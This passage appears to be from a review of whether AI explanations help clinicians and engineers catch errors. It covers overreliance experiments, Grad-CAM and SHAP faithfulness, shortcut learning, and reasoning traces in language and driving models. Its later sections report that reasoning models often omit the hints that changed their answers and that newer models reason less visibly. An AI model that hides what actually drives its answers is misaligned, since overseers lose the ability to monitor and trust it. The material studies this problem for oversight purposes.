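Some medical explanations are more like the path in the maze. Suppose a program reports a broken wrist and marks a thin line on the X-ray. The doctor can enlarge that spot and look for a break in the edge of the bone, which is much quicker than searching the whole image. If the break is clear, the advice is right. If the doctor sees nothing, either the program is wrong or the break is too faint for the doctor to recognize. This explanation can't reveal a missed fracture, which is the most dangerous error, because the program marks nothing and the doctor must search the whole image as before.

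For many illnesses, a doctor can verify only part of the case for a diagnosis. A program that suggests heart failure could list the patient's swollen ankles and weight gain of four kilograms in a week. The doctor can confirm both in a minute, and together they make heart failure more likely without proving it. Fok and Weld allow for such cases by describing verification as a spectrum. They suggest that a program that drew only 90% of a path through a maze could still save people enough effort to be useful.

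An explanation may also reveal a fault in the program, such as relying on a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. But Fok and Weld warn that the program's answer may still be right. The patient may have pneumonia anyway, and a doctor who simply rejects the finding could miss it, so the doctor has to read the X-ray from scratch. Such obvious faults are also rare. Wrong advice often comes with a believable reason, as in the film review.

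### The effort of checking

People may ignore an explanation even when it would let them check the advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. If a check takes two minutes and one suggestion in five is wrong, a doctor who checks everything spends ten minutes for each error they could find. If only one in a hundred is wrong, that rises to more than three hours.

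The researchers tested their account in five experiments with online participants, who had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 × 10 squares, seeing the path did not change how often people followed wrong suggestions. The researchers had expected this, because people could easily solve such mazes themselves. They had expected the path to help in mazes of 25 × 25 squares, but it did not. People who saw the path followed fewer wrong suggestions only in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, where finding the exit without help took real effort.

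Presentation also mattered. Another group received the path as written directions ("left, left, up, right") and followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw only the answer. The directions contained everything needed to catch the error, but readers had to trace them through the maze one square at a time. Written reasons in medicine could have the same problem, because checking a paragraph against the patient's notes may take as long as making the diagnosis.

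Two other changes reduced overreliance. In a small exploratory test, Vasconcelos and colleagues coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject advice once its error is obvious, but a program that could detect its own illegal step could also correct it without a person's help. In another experiment, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This suggests that people check more when more is at stake, which should be encouraging for medicine, although doctors with other patients waiting may have less time to check.

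### How much could an explanation help?

An explanation may also fail because there was little to gain from it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring the possible gain before testing an explanation on people. They define three quantities and illustrate them with a physician deciding whether to take a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not taking one scores a fixed value between 0 and 1, which they set at 0.5, whether or not the patient has the disease.

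- Best achievable gain = Ideal(patient's data) − Ideal(base rate only)
- Gain beyond what the person already knows = Ideal(patient's data) − Ideal(person's decision)
- Observed gain = Actual(with explanation) − Actual(without explanation)

"Ideal" is the average score of an imaginary decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the information in brackets. "Actual" is the average score of real people.

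The best achievable gain is the most that seeing a patient's data could improve the score of someone who otherwise knows only how common the disease is. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated this gain at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score possible from the base rate alone. If the gain were close to zero, treating every patient the same way would do almost as well as looking at each one, and no explanation could help much.

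The second quantity is how much of that gain doctors have missed. Here the ideal decision-maker sees the doctor's decision and draws the best possible conclusion from it. If the doctor has already used everything of value in the data, an explanation can add nothing. Experiments usually report the third quantity, which can be negative, like the value of a message in Harding and colleagues' formula.

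The explanation appears only in the last of the three quantities. A program computes its explanation from the patient's data and its own prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who has both can learn nothing more from it. The explanation can only help people who would otherwise fail to use all the information in the data, which includes every doctor.

Guo and colleagues used these quantities to reanalyse two older experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did poorly on their own. Heat maps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information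 to what people had already taken into account, and none changed accuracy by more than about two points.

Guo and colleagues also reject the claim that an explanation must let people verify the advice. A doctor can't diagnose a patient from a warning that a program is unreliable for very obese patients, but the warning could lead the doctor to rely more on their own examination and so avoid an error.

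An explanation could also help by showing that the doctor and the program used the same evidence. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a disease at 20%. A blood test then comes back positive, and this result is four times as common in people with the disease as in those without it, so the chance rises to 50%. If the program then suggests the disease because of the same test, the chance is still 50%, but a doctor who treats the suggestion as a second, independent positive result will arrive at 80%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show mathematically that this kind of double counting can make informative advice harmful. An explanation that named the blood test could warn the doctor against counting it twice, although it would not verify the diagnosis.

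One experiment gives some support for designing explanations around the information people lack. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, asked 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing a program's estimate. The researchers hid two features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, behind meaningless labels, so participants could not use them but one version of the program could. Seeing that version's estimate alone reduced people's average error by 6.0 percentage points, and the reduction was about the same (5.9 points) when ordinary feature scores were added. When the display also highlighted the features that gave the program information people lacked, the reduction grew to 6.9 points. This improvement is small, and the researchers had created the gap in people's knowledge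 themselves. They also measured average error, which does not show whether people resisted the program's worst estimates.

### Measuring whether people follow the right advice

To find out whether an explanation helps people catch errors, researchers need separate figures for right and wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues' method, which records a person's answer before and after the advice, provides two:

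- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after receiving right advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep after receiving wrong advice.

If the program is right in 80 of 100 cases, and doctors on their own are right 60% of the time whether or not the program is, each doctor starts with a wrong answer in 32 of the 80 cases where the program is right and a right answer in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. One doctor might correct 24 of the 32 wrong answers (75%) but keep only three of the 12 right ones (25%). Another might correct 16 (50%) and keep 11 (92%). Both would finish with 75 correct diagnoses, including the 48 cases where doctor and program were both right from the start, even though the second doctor is much better at resisting wrong advice.

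Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, but only ten reported relative AI reliance and only nine reported relative self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 tested people without expertise in the task or in AI.

The two ratios leave out cases in which the person and the program are both right or both wrong at the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes that researchers cannot tell in those cases whether people relied on the advice or simply agreed with it. But the ratios then miss one of the most valuable things an explanation could do, which is to help a person notice an error they share with the program. Suppose a doctor and a program both suspect pneumonia, and the program's explanation points to a shadow that was already on last year's X-ray. The doctor may realize that they are both wrong.

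Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by how a case turns out. They imagine two people with identical loan applications. A program makes the same prediction about both, but only one repays. If the lender follows the program each time, the standard definition calls this appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nothing could have distinguished them beforehand. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether people follow the program when it is more likely than they are to be right. This is a fairer way to judge an individual doctor, but it is less useful for judging a safeguard. If the 60% accurate doctor could not tell good suggestions from bad ones, following all of them would count as appropriate, and all 20 errors would get through.

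*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the program equally often, but chooses when to follow it as well as the available information allows. The gap between their results shows how much people lose by following the program in the wrong cases. The framework separately measures the loss from following it too often or too rarely overall, and a persuasive explanation can reduce only this second loss.

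A user who catches every error can still make the wrong decision. Fok and Weld describe a program that is right in only 10% of cases but gives explanations that always reveal whether it is right. With its help, someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82%, and someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%. Both would reject every wrong answer but would then have to find the right one themselves.

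### When people cannot check the answer

If explanations help only by allowing verification, they should be of little use to people who cannot verify the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested such people in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates and showed each one eight difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

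The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the model's answer. The others also saw its full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
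| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. A purely persuasive explanation would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, as with the doctor who follows 90% of all advice. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points but of wrong ones by only four. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation,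 at 47.3%.

The traces apparently contained some clues that participants could use, even though most participants could not solve the problems. When they called a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly, compared with 87% accepted and 56% judged correctly when they called it helpful. Perhaps they could recognize some bad reasoning without knowing the right solution. This fits Guo and colleagues' view that an explanation can be useful without allowing full verification.

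All the explanations were poor safeguards, though. Even people who saw arguments for and against accepted nearly half the wrong answers. Their advantage over people who saw only the answer was about seven judgements in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance in a group this small.

### When the evidence is one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 participants to assess eight claims with the help of an AI system whose evidence they could check. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw whether the system judged it true or false, how certain the system was, and two boxes that opened the documents behind its judgement. According to one document, the windmill claim came from a distorted quotation, and a windmill on a good site could generate the energy used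 to build it in three years or less.

One group also received written reasons for the system's judgement, another received reasons for its level of certainty, and a third received no explanation. Everyone then chose whether to use the system's judgement, which was wrong half the time, or do more research.

Participants used the system's judgement 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. The gap between right and wrong advice was much larger than Palod and colleagues found, as the verification theory would predict. However, the tasks in the two studies were very different, and because every participant in the fact-checking experiment had access to the documents, we cannot tell how much of the gap was due to the evidence. Participants could also choose to do more research without any penalty,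 whereas a doctor who orders another test delays treatment and uses up resources.

People checked the evidence less thoroughly when they received written reasons. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given reasons. Yet those two groups did not follow significantly more wrong judgements. Warren and colleagues suggest this may be because the reasons pointed to specific passages in the documents, which made misreadings easier to notice. Some participants reported spotting errors in the system's logic this way.

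In an early version of the task, people had to decide whether each claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. When the evidence is short and easy to understand, people may not need the advice. A patient's full medical record is long and hard to understand, but a doctor who had time to read all of it would have less use for a program that explained its conclusions.

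Evidence also has to be reliable. The researchers had removed the sources' names so that familiar ones would not sway participants, and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Many complained about the missing names. Some looked for other signs of quality and trusted documents with statistics more, though they couldn't know where the numbers came from.

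## Do heat maps and feature scores show what a model relied on?

Suppose a model reports pneumonia and its heat map colours a cloudy patch at the base of the right lung. The heat map is plausible if a radiologist would have pointed to the same patch. It is faithful if the patch led the model to report pneumonia, so that hiding the patch would change the output. A radiologist can judge plausibility from the X-ray, but faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model.

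A heat map can look plausible without being faithful to what the model relied on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) points out that a map may cover a lesion even though altering that region barely affects the prediction. A faithful map can also look absurd, for instance when it colours a hospital's marker in the corner of the film.

Researchers sometimes measure only plausibility. In *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 article about a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps at an average of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from X-rays that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the ratings do not show how plausible the maps look when the classifier is wrong.

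### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most common ways to make heat maps. The method works on convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer contains many pattern detectors, and each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the detector responded in each part of the image. In the last of these layers, the grid might be 14 × 14.

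To explain a pneumonia score, Grad-CAM takes five steps:

1. It runs the X-ray through the network and records every feature map in the last convolutional layer.
2. For each square of each map, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the pneumonia score would rise if the response in that square became slightly stronger.
3. It averages the gradients across each map, which gives one weight per map.
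4. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together, square by square.
5. It changes negative totals to zero and stretches the grid over the X-ray.

The heat in a square is max(0, Σ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ), where *A*ₖ is the response of detector *k* in that square and *w*ₖ is its weight. Suppose there are two detectors, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. Over the cloudy patch, their responses are 4 and 1, so the heat is 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. Over a rib, their responses are 1 and 5, so the weighted sum is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0. The heat is therefore 0, and Grad-CAM leaves the rib uncoloured.

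The doctor therefore never sees the evidence that counted against pneumonia. The map also doesn't show whether the cloudy patch raised the score because of its texture or because an electrode was lying on the patient's chest there. Because each detector has a single weight for the whole image, the map can be wrong about places where a detector mattered much more or less than usual.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested how faithful Grad-CAM's heat maps were to the network by covering patches of about 2,500 photographs and recording how much the network's score changed. The correlation between these changes and the heat maps was 0.254, where 1 would be a perfect match. This was higher than for the older methods they tested, but still weak.

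### How feature scores divide up a prediction

For data such as age and blood pressure, the best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the patient's features as the players, and the difference between the program's prediction for this patient and its average prediction as the winnings.

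Suppose a program puts the average pneumonia patient's risk of dying at 10%. For a patient who is 82, has low blood pressure and has a history of asthma, it estimates 22%, so SHAP has 12 percentage points to divide. It first needs the program's estimate for every combination of known facts:

- age alone gives 18%, blood pressure alone 16% and asthma alone 6%
- age and blood pressure give 30%, age and asthma 12%, and blood pressure and asthma 10%

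SHAP then adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one changes the estimate.

| Order | Age | Low blood pressure | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, blood pressure, asthma | +8 | +12 | −8 |
| Age, asthma, blood pressure | +8 | +10 | −6 |
| Blood pressure, age, asthma | +14 | +6 | −8 |
| Blood pressure, asthma, age | +12 | +6 | −6 |
| Asthma, age, blood pressure | +6 | +10 | −4 |
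| Asthma, blood pressure, age | +12 | +4 | −4 |
| Average (the feature's score) | +10 | +8 | −6 |

In the first row, the estimate goes from 10% to 18%, then to 30%, and finally down to 22%. The general formula for the score of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is a set of features that does not include *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the program's estimate from only those features. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The sum covers every such set *S*.

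Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

In practice, the scores are usually approximate. Exact scores require eight estimates for three features but more than a billion for 30, so the software takes samples. Most models also need a value for every feature, so to leave out blood pressure, the software substitutes values from other patients. A common shortcut ignores how features are related and may combine an 82-year-old's age with a baby's pulse. The scores then partly reflect how the model treats combinations that no real patient would have.

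Even exact scores can hide how much a feature's effect varies. In the example, age added 6 to 14 points, depending on which facts came before it, but the doctor sees only +10. The scores also describe the program, not the disease. The −6 for asthma accurately reflects what this program does, even though doctors consider asthma dangerous in pneumonia patients.

### Similar cases and readable models

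A program can also show past cases. An image network converts each image into a long list of numbers. Software can then find the training images whose lists are closest to that of the new patient's image and display them with their confirmed diagnoses. Another method estimates how much each training image influenced the prediction. Neither method shows what the images have in common. For example, two photographs of moles might match because both include a ruler.

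Other models are designed to be readable, so they need no separate explanation. A generalized additive model has one curve for each feature, and sometimes a few for pairs of features. It makes a prediction by adding up the values from these curves. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see what value the model adds for each age. The computer scientist Rich Caruana reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that such models are often as accurate as far more complex ones.

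An image model can be partly readable. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies small patches of a chest X-ray separately and then combines the results, so users can see how much each patch contributed, but not how the network classified it.

*Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) discusses two networks that predict whether a lump in the lung is cancerous and also score visible traits such as its roundness and texture. Their developers presented the traits as the explanation for the prediction, but Elton found no evidence that the prediction depended on them.

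### Maps that stay the same when the model is destroyed

If a heat map shows what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training.

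The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized the labels but could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so a person looking at the map could easily have thought the network had learned to recognize it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomization test depend on the images used. When a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, which is a very low standard for a safeguard.

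### Do maps point to the disease?

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven kinds of heat map with outlines that two radiologists had drawn around ten types of finding. Other radiologists marked the same X-rays as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its hottest point fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point the benchmark radiologists chose, and 66% less often for lung lesions. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, reports that the team concluded such maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

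The classifier detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, very well, scoring 0.969 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet Grad-CAM's hottest point landed on a device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the map or the model is wrong in such cases. Grad-CAM may have failed to show what the classifier used, or the classifier may have recognized these patients from other clues, such as signs that a portable machine had taken the X-ray at the bedside.

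Jaheen (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, using 1,345 mammogram images with cancer and three classifiers. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a cancer, so doctors need the most help with images of dense breasts. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the cancer, or within 5 millimetres of it, in 58% of images of less dense breasts but only 44% of images of dense ones. About half of this gap disappeared when Jaheen compared similar cancers, and chance could explain the rest.

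Jaheen then replaced the pixels that each map ranked highest with values blended from their surroundings, and did the same with the lowest-ranked pixels. In 94% to 99% of images, replacing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the classifier's score more than replacing the lowest-ranked ones, so the maps contained information about what the classifier used. But the classifiers relied less on the cancer in dense breasts. Some maps that missed the cancer may therefore have been faithful, and moving the highlighted area onto the cancer would have made those maps more plausible but less faithful.

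### How much the test itself matters

Poolpol and colleagues ran this kind of removal test on seven ways of making heat maps for a breast MRI classifier. They removed small squares from the scan, starting with the hottest, and recorded the classifier's confidence after each step. Confidence should fall faster when the map is more faithful. The table gives the average confidence over the whole process, so lower is better.

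| How they removed the squares | Random order | Grad-CAM order |
|---|---|---|
| Painted them black | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| Painted them white | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| Made the model ignore them | 0.512 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM looks hardly better than chance with black squares, but much better with the last method. This is probably because a scan full of black squares looks like nothing in the training data, so the classifier loses confidence whichever squares are missing. Anyone who hears that a heat map passed a faithfulness test therefore needs to know how the testers removed the pixels. The classifier in this study was also right only 57% of the time, so a better one might give different results.

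Newer medical systems are often vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. Developers commonly make heat maps for them from attention, the numbers that determine how strongly the model draws on each part of the image as it writes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered hundreds of chest X-rays one square at a time, measured how much the answer shifted, and compared those shifts with the attention map. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma and for the general model Qwen3-VL, the correlations were between −0.17 and −0.05, so squares with more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were close to zero.

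Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer with or without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. A heat map of its attention would still highlight part of the X-ray, although the X-ray had almost no effect on the answer.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report that two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed their tests, but the difference between these and the vision-language models is smaller than this suggests. Grad-CAM maps from one classifier put 21% of their heat inside the radiologists' outlines, about the same as the best MedGemma maps. The stronger evidence against the attention maps is that they did not match the effects of covering squares of the image. The vision-language models had no more than eight billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest commercial systems. These 2026 studies suggest that Grad-CAM can roughly indicate what an ordinary classifier used, but that attention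 maps from the vision-language models tested so far are unreliable.

### Two flaws that developers found

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a model that learned readable rules from the same data produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana describes this in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

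The pattern was real because patients with asthma sought help sooner and hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, so fewer of them died (Caruana, 2017). But a program that used the pattern to send such patients home would take away the treatment that had kept them alive. Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those with asthma had received intensive treatment too. The team decided the network was not safe to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler, more readable method.

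Caruana and others returned to predicting pneumonia risk in their 2015 paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. It used an additive model, which lets developers see an unwanted pattern and delete it without rebuilding the rest.

In the second case, models appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, but *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that they relied on image features unrelated to the disease. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers built a model typical of those in dozens of studies and created hundreds of variants. The models were less accurate on X-rays from new sources. The researchers then used explanation methods to find the shortcuts, which included markings on the films such as arrows. If most of the COVID-19 images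 come from one hospital and most of the others from another, anything that distinguishes the hospitals will help a model get the right answer.

According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*, DeGrave thought it unlikely that any hospital had used the models on patients, because doctors were diagnosing COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

### Searching for a flaw that nobody suspects

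The COVID-19 researchers knew from the drop in accuracy that something was wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a flaw that nobody suspects. In one experiment, they trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag onto every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. These networks relied heavily on the tag. Adding it to another X-ray changed the answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

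When the tag was in the image, heat maps highlighted it, but they also tended to do so for a normal network that ignored the tag, which would be a false alarm. When the tag was absent, the maps did not reliably show that the network was flawed. In another version, the flaw was a blurred background, which was hard to detect from the maps even though the researchers knew what to look for.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who saw only the predictions of a flawed classifier gave it a median rating of 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, the rating was 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection. When the researchers told people about possible flaws, only one group gave a rating as low as 2. This group saw scores for how much the classifier depended on preselected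 concepts, such as stripes. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different measure and argued that some explanations may reveal unknown flaws after all.

### From a thousand cases to one

Even poor heat maps can reveal a flaw if a developer looks at enough of them. Suppose a map's hottest point falls on a corner marker in 30% of X-rays when a model relies on the marker, and in 20% when it does not. A developer could compare 1,000 maps from a suspect model with 1,000 from a model trained on X-rays without markers. The hottest point would fall on the marker in about 300 maps from the suspect model and 200 from the other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

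A doctor has only one map. If one model in ten has this flaw, a hottest point on the marker raises the chance that this model has it from 10% to about 14%, while a hottest point on the lung lowers it to about 9%. Neither result would justify treating the patient differently.

Developers can also correct the flaw for every future case, whereas a doctor who finds one during a consultation can only ignore the program and start again. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses in photographs, and Grad-CAM maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added more photographs of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

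The asthma pattern is an exception, because a doctor could catch it from a single case. If the program estimated a low risk and the display showed −6 for asthma, many doctors would recognize that something was wrong, because the feature has a name and its score contradicts medical knowledge. They would still have to notice it in a list of perhaps 30 features. In an X-ray, the equivalent fault might be a slight difference in brightness between two hospitals' scanners, which has no name and might not be visible to a doctor.

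### Should medicine use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones afterwards. An explanation produced afterwards only approximates the model, since one that matched it in every case could replace it. The explanation is therefore wrong in some cases, and the doctor does not know which ones. Elton writes that Rudin also considers it a myth that readable models must be less accurate.

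Rudin's argument is strongest for data such as age, blood pressure and medical history. Each feature already has a meaning, and Caruana's results suggest that a readable model often loses little or no accuracy. Where that is true, a hospital has little reason to choose a model whose mistakes are harder to find.

Elton replies that the best systems for images are all deep neural networks. Even heavily compressed networks that do well on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, need at least 100,000 adjustable numbers. A chest X-ray of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels contains about a million brightness values, none of which means anything alone, and a doctor could not read a model with a curve for each one. Raw signals pose the same problem, because a heart trace is a sequence of thousands of voltages. Developers could first measure named features, such as the width of the heart, and give only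 those to a readable model. But the model would then miss everything they had not measured, and if a neural network took the measurements, that step would still be unreadable.

Elton also notes that networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. In one study of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, researchers trained the same network several times, changing only its random starting weights. The networks were equally accurate, but their heat maps differed. Elton sees this as one reason to doubt that anyone can explain such networks simply. The finding could also support Rudin, because if many different models are equally accurate, one of them may be readable.

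Elton proposes that a model that people can't interpret should at least output a confidence level for both its decision and its explanation, and warn the doctor when a patient is unlike those in its training data. Such a warning would not have exposed the asthma flaw, because the training data included many patients with asthma.

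## When a model writes out its reasons, do those reasons govern what it does?

A written explanation can name a cause for a model's answer, while a heat map only shows which parts of the input influenced it. But the written explanation reveals a fault in the model only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the answer actually depends on. A language model can write a convincing reason for an answer that depends on something else.

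### How a model writes its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates each token from the user's question, any images, and whatever it has already written. When a reasoning trace comes before the answer, the model can record an intermediate result there and build on it in the next line, much as a person uses scrap paper.

A model's answer doesn't have to depend on the reasons it writes out, though. The question and the images are still available when the model produces its answer, so the answer can depend on them directly. In an easy case, the computation that produces a single token may be enough to settle the diagnosis before the model has written any reasons, and the reasons it then writes only justify that diagnosis. Reasons that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer.

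Training often does little to make a model's written reasoning match how it reached its answer, because developers commonly reward a right answer whether or not the two match.

### Changing the reasons or adding a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasons determine its answer by deleting them or replacing them with false ones, changing nothing else, and letting the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the original reasons probably did not determine it.

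Researchers can also add a hint to the question without editing the trace. Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and diagnoses heart failure. The researchers add a line saying that the referring doctor suspects pneumonia, and the model now diagnoses pneumonia. If this happens consistently over repeated runs, the added line must have changed the answer, because nothing else was different. If the trace mentions only the fever and the X-ray, it leaves out the reason for the change.

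In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers ran this kind of test on models that are now old. Some hints were blunt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Readers may have even less reasoning to check in newer models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

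### What NVIDIA's driving models produce

A driving vision-language-action model takes camera images and produces both text and a planned path for the car. Researchers can measure how much the written reasons influence the path by changing the text and seeing how many metres the path moves. Many of the tests use Alpamayo, a family of models that the chipmaker NVIDIA lets developers download.

According to NVIDIA's summary *LLM Info* (last updated August 2026), the models receive video from several cameras, a record of the car's recent motion and optional text such as a navigation instruction. They then write a "chain of causation", often a single sentence that gives a decision and its cause. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reproduces this example: "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red."

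A second network, called the action expert, plans the path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points, one for each tenth of a second. It uses the first network's internal representation, which carries information from the camera images as well as from the sentence. The path can therefore depend on the red light in the image without depending on the words "red traffic light".

NVIDIA tries to link a model's written reasons to its driving during training. The models first learn to imitate driving clips labelled with the cause of each decision. Reinforcement learning then rewards them when the reasons and the path agree. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward with three parts: the quality of the reasons, their agreement with the path, and the quality of the path itself, including whether it avoids collisions. For the first Alpamayo model, NVIDIA reports that reinforcement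 learning improved agreement by 37%. The company says the result makes driving decisions "inspectable and auditable" for safety validation.

The people inspecting them are mainly engineers. NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes", although it also reports successful tests of the first model on city roads. Developers use the large models to train smaller ones that fit on a car's computer. They can train a smaller model to copy only the paths, so the model in the car need not write any reasons. Developers also use the large models to evaluate other driving models and label clips for training.

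Faithfulness still matters for debugging. NVIDIA suggests using the traces to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or path planning. Suppose a car swerves and its trace mentions an obstacle that wasn't there. If that text didn't influence the path, training the model to stop mentioning nonexistent obstacles may not fix the swerve.

### One scene with five sets of reasons

Chembu and colleagues tested how the text influenced the model in a scene where a car was accelerating straight through a junction on a green light. They replaced the model's own reasons with five other texts in turn, keeping the camera images and the record of the car's motion the same. One text warned that a pedestrian was approaching the crossing. Another said the light had turned red and the car must brake immediately. The other three called for accelerating, turning left and turning right.

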